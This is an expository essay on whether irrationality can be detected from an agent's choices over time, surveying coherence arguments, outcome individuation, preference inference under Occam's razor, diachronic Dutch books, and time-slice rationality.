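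The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else, it maximises utility perfectly. So even if we know that a system maximises some utility function, we don't know whether it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

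*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* largely agrees with Shah. Ngo tries to extend the axioms from preferences at one moment to behaviour over time, and finds that the result depends on how outcomes are defined.

An outcome could be defined as a world-history, the entire course of the universe. Suppose an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up where it started but $150 poorer. It may prefer histories in which it makes a round trip, as tourists do when they pay to fly to Paris and back. For any set of choices, some utility function over histories gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which the agent makes those choices, so under this definition no observed choices can be inconsistent.

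The alternative is that an outcome is a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. A coherent agent then has a fixed utility u(s) for each state s, and values being in that state at

V(s) = u(s) + max E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and the agent picks the action that maximizes it. The agent's past matters only as evidence about the present or future. On this definition the round trip looks incoherent, because the agent could have stayed in San Francisco and kept the $150.

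However, Ngo points out that some reasonable goals can't be defined in terms of world-states. A writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

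The round trip can be consistent even if the agent assigns utilities to world-states, because it never returns to exactly the same state. It may come back sunburned, it has new memories, and the sun has moved. If it values this slightly different San Francisco enough, the trip was worth $150. The ice-cream reversal can be consistent for the same reason. Suppose the passer-by assigns a utility of 1 to having an ice cream while remembering that she has just refused one, 0.5 to having no ice cream, and 0 to having an ice cream without that memory. She should then refuse the first offer and accept the second.

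Ngo's verdict against her relies on people normally ignoring such small differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them. He therefore suggests that we stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask whether an agent is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. The difficulty depends little on the definitions, because under either one somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter.

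### Which differences can justify a preference?

The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for deciding this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly.

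Maurice's preferences form a cycle, but they make sense. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. He ranks staying home without being a coward first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying home as a coward.

But the same redescription can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines Herb, who invests only to get the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

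Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice can make staying at home worse, so Maurice may count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Herb wants only a return from Fiat, and the alternative he turned down does not affect that return, so he apparently may not count choosing Fiat as a different outcome depending on what he turned down.

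Broome's rule lets transitivity rule out some patterns of choice again, but followers of David Hume cannot accept it. They hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, and the rule forbids certain individual preferences outright. Broome concludes that they have to allow any pattern of choices.

The rule is also hard to apply. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down real ones. Whether that feeling justifies distinguishing two ways of staying at home depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, which in turn seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to distinguish them. And if his feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred does not. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity applies in some areas of life and not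 in others. An observer would then have to decide which areas those are, which requires much the same judgement.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed leaving the judgement to the agent by asking Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he has not noticed the cycle, or has noticed it but does not care about the difference, they are irrational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test relies on comparisons nobody could offer, such as mountaineering against "home when the only alternative is Rome". He also argues that a person can have good reasons for a cycle without passing the test, and can pass it for reasons unrelated to the cycle. Dreier's test requires Maurice's answers as well as his choices, so it cannot support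 a verdict from behaviour alone.

Even a short observation window requires such judgements. Mamou repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes a small apple over a big one. He could make all three choices within a minute, and anyone who knew the manners involved would see nothing wrong with them.

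### What the agent actually prefers

Grace replies to Shah differently, arguing that the axioms apply to the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. An observer may be able to invent preferences that would make the agent's behaviour coherent, but that does not mean the agent has them.

In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or prefers this exact sequence of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is incoherent whatever the observer supposes.

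Conflicting preferences can affect an agent's later behaviour even when they don't show in its current behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to revise them, and its designers or competitors may also push it to do so. Grace therefore thinks coherence arguments show that some behaviour is more likely, even though they rule nothing out. She adds that the pressure to become coherent can't be overwhelming, since humans still choose inconsistently between Allais's lotteries.

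This is a good answer to anyone who treats a possible excuse as proof of rationality, but it is less help to an observer who can see only the agent's choices. Grace isn't sure when something inside an agent counts as a preference. She suggests that the answer may depend on whether that thing tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in many circumstances, which the observer would have to check by looking at behaviour again.

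### Is the simplest explanation enough?

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, since it seems needlessly elaborate to suppose that the passer-by values ice cream only when she remembers refusing one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine whether simplicity is enough to identify the right explanation. Their paper concerns AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

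An agent can be modelled as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π is what it would do in every possible situation. A planner and reward function explain the agent if the planner, given R, produces that policy, written p(R) = π.

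Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help. Even so, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner always maps that reward function to that policy. The table applies this to the passer-by who refuses an ice cream and then accepts one.

| What she wants | How she chooses | How rational she is |
|---|---|---|
| An ice cream, at both offers | Usually picks what she wants, but slipped at the first offer | Made one mistake |
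| To refuse first and accept second | Always picks what she wants | Made no mistakes |
| To accept first and refuse second | Always picks the opposite of what she wants | Wrong every time |
| Nothing in particular | Refuses first and accepts second, whatever she wants | Has nothing to get wrong |

Most people would choose the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that the absurd explanations in the other three rows are about as simple as any can be:

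1. Any planner and reward function that explain the agent also determine its policy. Describing them therefore can't take a much shorter program than describing the policy.
2. Given the policy, a few extra instructions produce each absurd explanation. For the second row, they are to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and always to take the highest reward.
3. The absurd explanations are therefore only slightly longer than the shortest possible one.

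They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function makes almost no difference to complexity. So for any sensible account of what someone wants and how well she pursues it, there is an almost equally simple account on which she wants the opposite and pursues it so badly that she behaves in the same way.

These results hold for programming languages in which short programs can perform basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol, but only by building that explanation into the language.

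Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to include the exact size of every human bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree. The conjecture seems plausible, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If it is false, the sensible explanation is roughly as simple as the absurd ones, and we still can't use simplicity to choose between them.

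### Assumptions over seconds and over years

People do judge one another's rationality, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. The earlier calculations about tea and coffee relied on similar ones, namely that a cup of tea was the same outcome each time the experimenter offered it, that the woman's preference changed slowly, and that she usually chose what she preferred.

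Assuming a slow rate of change is much safer over a second than over a year, because over a second the observer hardly needs to know the rate. Suppose he knows only that the agent's preference has between a 0.2% and a 20% chance of flipping each month. The table shows how strongly a reversal favours random choice over a real preference if she makes errors 2% of the time.

| Time between the two choices | Likelihood ratio if preferences flip slowly (0.2% a month) | Likelihood ratio if they flip quickly (20% a month) |
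|---|---|---|
| One second | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| One year | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose two observers disagree by a factor of 100 about how often preferences change. They will still agree on how strong the evidence of irrationality is if a person reverses her preference after a second, but if she reverses it after a year, one will think the reversal fairly strong evidence and the other will think it worthless. This assumes that preferences change at a steady rate. A person who is still making up her mind when she first answers can change it in a second, so the observer should also check that she had time to think.

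An observer can also check more easily that two outcomes are the same when they are close together in time. Between two offers a second apart, the passer-by has aged by a second, remembers refusing and has learned that the vendor is persistent. The observer can ask of each change, as Broome would, whether it gives her a good reason to want an ice cream that she did not want before. Over a year, thousands of things change, most of which he never sees, and some of them probably do give her a good reason.

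A short period of observation does much less to support the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer. Someone who always picked the opposite of what she wanted would look the same over a second as over fifty years. An observer could ask her what she wants, but would then have to assume that her answers are not reversed too.

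## Whether rationality makes demands across time

Suppose an observer had an accurate record of everything an agent ever preferred and believed, so he did not have to infer it from her choices. He could see that at noon she thought rain was 80% likely and at one o'clock she thought it was 20% likely, or that she wanted one thing at 25 and the opposite at 65. He still would not know whether the mismatch was irrational, because the four axioms apply only to attitudes held at a single time. He would need a diachronic requirement, one that covers attitudes held at different times.

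### Two rules for belief

Philosophers have worked out such requirements most fully for credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The best known is conditionalization. Write P₀ for a person's credences before she learns some fact E, and P₁ for her credences just afterwards. For every claim H, conditionalization requires that

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

When an agent learns evidence E and nothing more, her new credence in a hypothesis H must equal the credence she previously had in H given E. In an example from Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, a woman is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. It cannot land without launching, so her credence in a landing given a launch is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If she then learns only that it has launched, she should become 75% confident that it will land.

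Bas van Fraassen proposed another rule, Reflection, in 1984. It concerns the credences that a person expects to have later:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

The Reflection principle requires an agent's present credence in a hypothesis H to be n, on the supposition that her later credence in H will be n. *Time-Slice Rationality* (Hedden 2015) gives the example of an unopened envelope containing an agent's blood test results. If she knows that she will be optimistic about her health once she has read them, she should be optimistic already. Reflection is strictly synchronic, because it compares her present credence in H with her present beliefs about what she will think later. But it requires her to trust her own future opinions in a way that she need not trust anyone else's.

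### A certain loss over time

The main argument for both rules is that people who break them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that it will rain on Saturday, but knows that by tomorrow she will be only 20% confident. Today she thinks 80 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, so she buys one from a bookie. Tomorrow she will think the bet is worth 20 cents, so she will sell it back at that price and lose 60 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss is called a diachronic Dutch book. She is vulnerable to one because she violates Reflection, which requires her to be 20% confident today.

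The bookie can be sure of exploiting her only if he knows in advance which way her credence will move. If an unexpected forecast had lowered it from 80% to 20%, she might have lost the same 60 cents, but he could not have been sure of that profit when he sold her the bet. The forecast might have raised her credence instead, and then he would have had to buy the bet back for more than she paid.

David Lewis's argument for conditionalization also depends on this knowledge. Suppose the bookie knows that the woman following the rover will become only 50% confident of a landing if it launches, instead of 75%. He offers her three bets, each of which she considers fair at the time:

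1. Before the launch, she pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the rover lands. She gets her $75 back if it never launches.
2. Also before the launch, she makes a side bet that wins her $15 if the rover launches and costs her $10 if it doesn't.
3. If the rover launches, he pays her $50 for a promise to pay him $100 if it lands.

| What the rover does | Refundable bet | Side bet | Bet after the launch | Total |
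|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never launches | $0 | −$10 | Not offered | −$10 |
| Launches and lands | +$25 | +$15 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Launches but fails to land | −$75 | +$15 | +$50 | −$10 |

Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* that someone who sees the loss coming can still be led into it by a persistent bookie. In the rain example, suppose she knows that tomorrow he will offer her 20 cents for a promise to pay $1 if it rains, whatever she does today, and that she will accept. By her present credence, that promise will cost her an average of 80 cents, an expected loss of 60 cents. Buying today's bet at 80 cents leaves her expected loss the same but makes it certain. If he adds a penny to today's deal, she will take it, even though she knows she will then lose 59 cents whether or not it rains.

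Rabinowicz nevertheless denies that this makes her irrational. She may have good grounds to expect that someone will brainwash her into doubting that it will rain. Reflection would require her to adopt those doubts now, which would be foolish. In Hedden's more ordinary example, someone going out drinking expects that, once drunk, she will overestimate how safely she can drive home. She should not adopt that opinion now.

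### Two people with one bank account

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen argued that the reasoning behind diachronic Dutch books would also make ordinary disagreement between two people irrational. Suppose a husband and wife share a bank account, and he is 80% confident of rain while she is 20% confident. A bookie sells the husband, for 80 cents, a bet that pays one dollar if it rains, and buys the same bet from the wife for 20 cents. The couple lose 60 cents for certain, as the woman who changed her mind did. Yet neither is irrational, because sensible people can disagree about the weather. Christensen concluded that a sure loss does not show that one person with different credences on two days is irrational either.

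Rabinowicz makes the same point about preferences. Suppose the wife prefers a red lamp to a blue one and a blue lamp to a green one, while the husband prefers green to red. They own the blue lamp. She pays a dealer to swap it for the red one, he pays to swap the red one for the green one, and she pays to swap the green one for the blue one. They have paid for three swaps and own the blue lamp again, so they have been money-pumped even though neither has cyclic preferences.

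A person usually cares about her own future and can plan for it, whereas two people may have little to do with each other. Easwaran and Stern think this is what matters, since on their view Dutch book arguments have force when the parties share the value at stake and can coordinate their actions. A couple with a joint account who can talk before they bet therefore have some reason to agree on the odds, and a person usually has much more reason to agree with herself tomorrow. If Easwaran and Stern are right, the pressure to be coherent should usually weaken over longer periods, because a person can coordinate with herself next week much more easily than with herself in thirty years.

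Philosophers disagree about how much the betting argument establishes. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard, the argument works for the laws of probability but fails for Reflection, and Mahtani leaves open whether it works for conditionalization. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, argues that Dutch books at one time, Dutch books over time and disagreements between equals all come from the same kind of uncorrected fault. On this view, an ideally rational agent would avoid all three, but Miller does not hold humans to that ideal.

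### Forgetting breakfast

Hedden's most persuasive example against both Conditionalization and Reflection is someone eating a bowl of cereal. She is certain what she is having for breakfast, but expects to have no idea in ten years what it was. Conditionalization lets her credences change only when she learns something, and forgetting is not learning, so it requires her to stay certain about the cereal for the rest of her life. Reflection requires her to be uncertain now, while she is eating it, because she expects to be uncertain later.

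She is also open to a Dutch book. If her credence will drop to 30% in ten years, a bookie can sell her a one-dollar bet on the cereal for $1 today and buy it back then for 30 cents. Almost everyone forgets what they ate for breakfast and knows they will, so almost everyone can be exploited this way.

A person may have to give up a certainty even when her memory is perfect. In an example Hedden takes from Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains, and nobody touches her memory. During the journey she is rightly certain of her route. But once she arrives, she would remember mountains either way, so her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 50%, even though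 she has learned nothing new about her route.

One can defend conditionalization by limiting it to people who have lost no evidence, and Reflection by limiting it to people who do not expect to lose evidence or become irrational. Hedden accepts the limited version of Reflection, but considers it a special case of a more general rule that one should defer to anyone who is better informed and reasons well, whether that is a weather forecaster or one's future self. He objects that the limited version of conditionalization leaves open what a forgetful person should believe.

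These limits also make the rules harder to apply to a long record. To show that someone's credence in 2026 conflicts with her credence in 2016, the observer has to know both what she learned and what she forgot in between.

### Time-slice rationality

Hedden concludes that there are no fundamental diachronic requirements. He calls his view time-slice rationality, where a time slice is a person at a single moment. He claims that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times. He also claims that her beliefs about her own past or future opinions should affect her in the same way as her beliefs about other people's opinions.

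One of his arguments starts from a mild form of internalism, the view that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's own perspective. A person's perspective at noon consists of her mental states at noon. What she believed last year matters only if it has left a trace in her mind, such as a memory.

Hedden's other argument concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, as both or as neither. If one copy then learns something, conditionalization ties that copy's new credences to the original woman's only if the copy and the original are the same person. But Hedden argues that we need to know only the copy's evidence to work out what she should believe.

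Hedden's own later paper, *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* (2019), weakens this argument. He points out that many requirements at a single time also depend on facts about identity. It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its negation, but not for two agents to believe one each, and in some puzzle cases it is unclear how many agents there are. If unclear identity were enough to discredit a requirement, it would also discredit the ban on contradictory beliefs. The argument from internalism does not have this problem.

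Hedden still has to explain why erratic people seem irrational. His example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, without any new evidence. A conference of physicists who hold different views does not seem irrational. Hedden explains the difference with Uniqueness, the principle that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. On this view there is a single rational set of starting credences, P, and anyone whose total evidence is E should have credence P(H | E) in any hypothesis H. Frank's evidence is the same all day, so at most one of his opinions can be rational. The physicists at the conference presumably have different evidence, so their disagreement need not be irrational.

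This rule gives the same results as conditionalization while a person only gains evidence, but it lets her credence fall when she forgets what she ate for breakfast. Uniqueness is controversial, however, because many philosophers think reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Podgorski (2016) adds in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that Uniqueness may not even make Frank irrational. If a person's evidence consists of what she believes, Frank's evidence changes every time he changes his mind. If it consists only of her experiences at that moment, it is too limited to support much.

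Someone who rejects Uniqueness can still say that it is irrational to be disposed to switch for no reason. Having that disposition is a fault at a single moment, and Frank's behaviour over the day is good evidence that he has it. But on this version of the view, which Hedden mentions but does not prefer, a single change of mind need not be a fault.

### Changing what one ultimately wants

In his book *Reasons Without Persons*, Hedden extends his view to preferences. In a critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) reports that Hedden considers and rejects a rule that ultimate preferences must never change. Ultimate preferences rank fully specified possibilities, so learning what an option will lead to cannot by itself change them.

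Lenman uses a variation on a case from Derek Parfit to illustrate what can go wrong. A young Russian nobleman gives generously to liberal causes. In old age he has become a conservative, and gives to causes that undo the effect of his earlier gifts. At both ages he would rather have kept his money than have made both donations. The case resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hedden analyses diachronic Dutch books in the same way. He thinks that the "ought" of rationality applies to single decisions and not to sequences, so on his view the nobleman can be unfortunate without being irrational.

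On Hedden's view, the change still shows that the person was irrational at some point, though the change itself is not irrational. He holds that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational for a given body of evidence, and he favours a stronger version on which the same set is rational whatever the evidence. On the stronger version, someone who ranks a liberal Russia above a conservative one at 25 and below it at 65 must have had an irrational preference at one age or the other. An observer with a complete record could conclude this however many years had passed, but would not know which ranking was irrational.

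Few people will accept so strong a premise. Lenman objects that complete possible worlds are too large for anyone to have preferences about, and that Hedden's argument for a single correct ranking is much too quick. Followers of Hume would say that both of the nobleman's outlooks could be rational. If so, the record shows no fault unless there is also a rule against changing preferences. Whether a change of preference can reveal irrationality therefore depends largely on whether a single preference can be irrational, which was also the difficulty with Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes.

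### Rules for reasoning

Podgorski grants that what a person should believe at each moment depends only on her mental states at that moment, but denies that this rules out diachronic requirements. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that a flying arrow never moves because it occupies just one position at any instant, but motion takes place over an interval. Similarly, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over an interval. Podgorski suggests that some requirements of rationality likewise apply to processes that take time, such as reasoning.

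Podgorski's main example involves a liar called Minnie, who enjoys breaking her promises but is superstitious and always keeps those made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she has promised to come to a party. Her host knows all this and starts to form a belief about whether she will come, which takes a moment. Just as he finishes, he will forget the date. His remaining evidence will then suggest that she won't come, so the time-slice view implies that he should believe this at that moment. But to arrive at that belief on time, he would have to ignore excellent evidence while he still had it. Podgorski thinks this would be bizarre, even if the host knew that he was about to forget.

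Hedden could reply that the host's belief is unsupported once he has forgotten the date, and that nobody can be blamed for a brief delay in dropping it. This seems right about the belief, but it leaves out the reasoning, which was good. The time-slice view also has trouble with people who discard evidence deliberately. Suppose a researcher burns the notes that count against her theory, forgets them, and at every moment believes exactly what her evidence then supports. A time-slice theorist can criticise her decision to burn the notes only if it was a bad one given what she wanted and believed when she made it.

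In *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Hlobil (2015) gives an argument that does not involve forgetting. Suppose two people believe that a bakery's lights are off, that if the bakery is open its lights are on, and that if it is closed its lights are off. Both then conclude that the bakery is closed.

- One reasons that if it were open the lights would be on, and they are off. This is valid.
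- The other reasons that if it is closed the lights are off, and they are off. This is a fallacy, since on that basis alone the lights could also be off in an open bakery.

Two people can have the same beliefs before and the same beliefs afterwards, even though only one of them committed a fallacy in between. Hlobil concludes that there are rational requirements on how people move from one set of beliefs to another. An opponent may say that the two people now hold the resulting belief for different reasons, which is a difference at a single time. Hlobil answers that a demon could directly give someone the same belief with the same bad support, and that person would not have committed the fallacy.

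These are good arguments that some diachronic requirements exist, but they are little help to an observer comparing attitudes years apart. The requirements Podgorski and Hlobil defend apply to pieces of reasoning, many of which take only seconds, and neither argues that a person's opinions at 65 must match her opinions at 25. A record of what the two people outside the bakery believed would not show which of them made the mistake. A record of the nobleman's preferences would not show whether he became a conservative through careful reflection, a bad argument or a blow to the head.

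### Keeping to a plan

Some philosophers defend a diachronic requirement on intentions instead. Michael Bratman argues that people are planning agents who settle some questions in advance so that they can organise other decisions around the answers. This works only if they do not keep reopening those questions without reason.

Plans are especially useful when a person's preferences do not settle what to do. Suppose a woman cannot rank a trip to Paris against a trip to Rome. She decides on Rome and pays a $100 deposit, then switches to Paris and pays another, then switches back and pays a third. If $100 is too little to settle the choice, each decision is permissible given her preferences at the time, and those preferences need not have changed. On a view like Bratman's, she can still be criticised for dropping a plan when nothing had happened to justify reconsidering it.

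Lenman reports that Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful but not a requirement of rationality. Rabinowicz takes a similar view of self-control. He agrees that people need some ability to commit themselves in advance, but thinks someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment. Both sides can agree that the woman wasted her deposits, so they disagree partly about whether to call her irrational or just badly organised.

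If Bratman is right, the observer needs to know what the agent intended as well as what she preferred and believed. If she only predicted that she would go to Rome, and never decided to, she has not abandoned a plan by going to Paris.

### Why some sequences merely look irrational

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why people see irrationality in such sequences even if there are no diachronic requirements. In one example, a game-show contestant knows that one box contains a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday. She chooses which box to put a $50 voucher in, and immediately afterwards chooses which box to take. She slightly prefers the beach holiday, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday, without the voucher.

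This looks irrational because she could have had both the skiing holiday and the $50. But placing the voucher was a sensible bet if she thought her preference was at least as likely to last as to change, and choosing the skiing holiday was sensible once she preferred it.

In a second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise but does not know which box contains which prize. Everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch holiday turns out to be in box A, and she takes it. She too misses out on $50, but nobody would call her irrational.

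Doody's explanation is that people want to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, because others prefer partners who are predictable and do not lose bets. The contestant in the first show could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, whereas the one in the second show could not have hidden her bad luck, since the audience knew the odds. If the first contestant cared enough about how she came across, she had a reason to take the beach holiday when she made her final choice, and ignoring that reason would be a mistake at that single moment.

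This account also explains why people are more forgiving after a long gap. Doody discusses Sartre's story of a student torn between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis, and imagines that he joins the army, finishes his training and then goes home. He would have done better to stay at home, but few people would call him irrational. The stakes are much higher than in a game show, and months have passed. When two choices are seconds apart, we tend to assume that the person could have decided on both together, and deliberately choosing a sequence that throws away $50 would be a mistake. After many years, the person and everyone else may have forgotten what she used to want, so ignoring it no longer spoils her story.

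The philosopher Sarah Moss, whom Doody quotes, suggests a simpler explanation. She observes that people are most inclined to condemn changes of mind that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic, and these features may be evidence that the person did not really change her mind. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a real change of preference within a second is very unlikely.

If everyone knows that the change was real, the criticism should fade on Moss's explanation, but on Doody's it should persist as long as the person could have hidden the change. Doody's contestant still looks irrational although the story says that she had a change of heart, which favours Doody's explanation. But readers may find it hard to believe in a change of heart that takes a few seconds, even when they are told to assume it. Doody also admits that the evolutionary origin proposed for the desire is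 speculative.

### What a complete record would prove

Even when the observer has a complete record, what a mismatch would prove depends on what rationality requires. The table applies to an agent that was coherent at each moment.

| What rationality requires | Her credences differ, but her evidence is the same | Her ultimate preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only coherence at each moment | No fault | No fault |
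| The one correct set of credences and preferences at each moment (Hedden) | She was wrong at least once | She was wrong at least once |
| Conditionalization and unchanging ultimate preferences | The change was a fault | The change was a fault |
| Good reasoning (Podgorski and Hlobil) | Depends on how she changed her mind | Depends on how she changed her mind, if the view extends to preferences |

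If all requirements are synchronic, a long record can only be indirect evidence of irrationality, because the fault has to lie in a particular moment. Such evidence can still be strong if a pattern recurs, as in the repeated cycles of choices discussed earlier or Frank's changes of opinion, but a single reversal over ten years is much weaker.

If rationality has diachronic requirements, an observer can fault a change in an agent's beliefs or plans without showing that she was irrational at any one moment. But he first has to rule out everything that would have justified the change. He has to check that she neither gained nor lost evidence relevant to the belief, or that she had no reason to reconsider the plan. He might manage this for a single hour by finding out what she read and whom she spoke to, but over forty years he would need to know most of what had happened to her.
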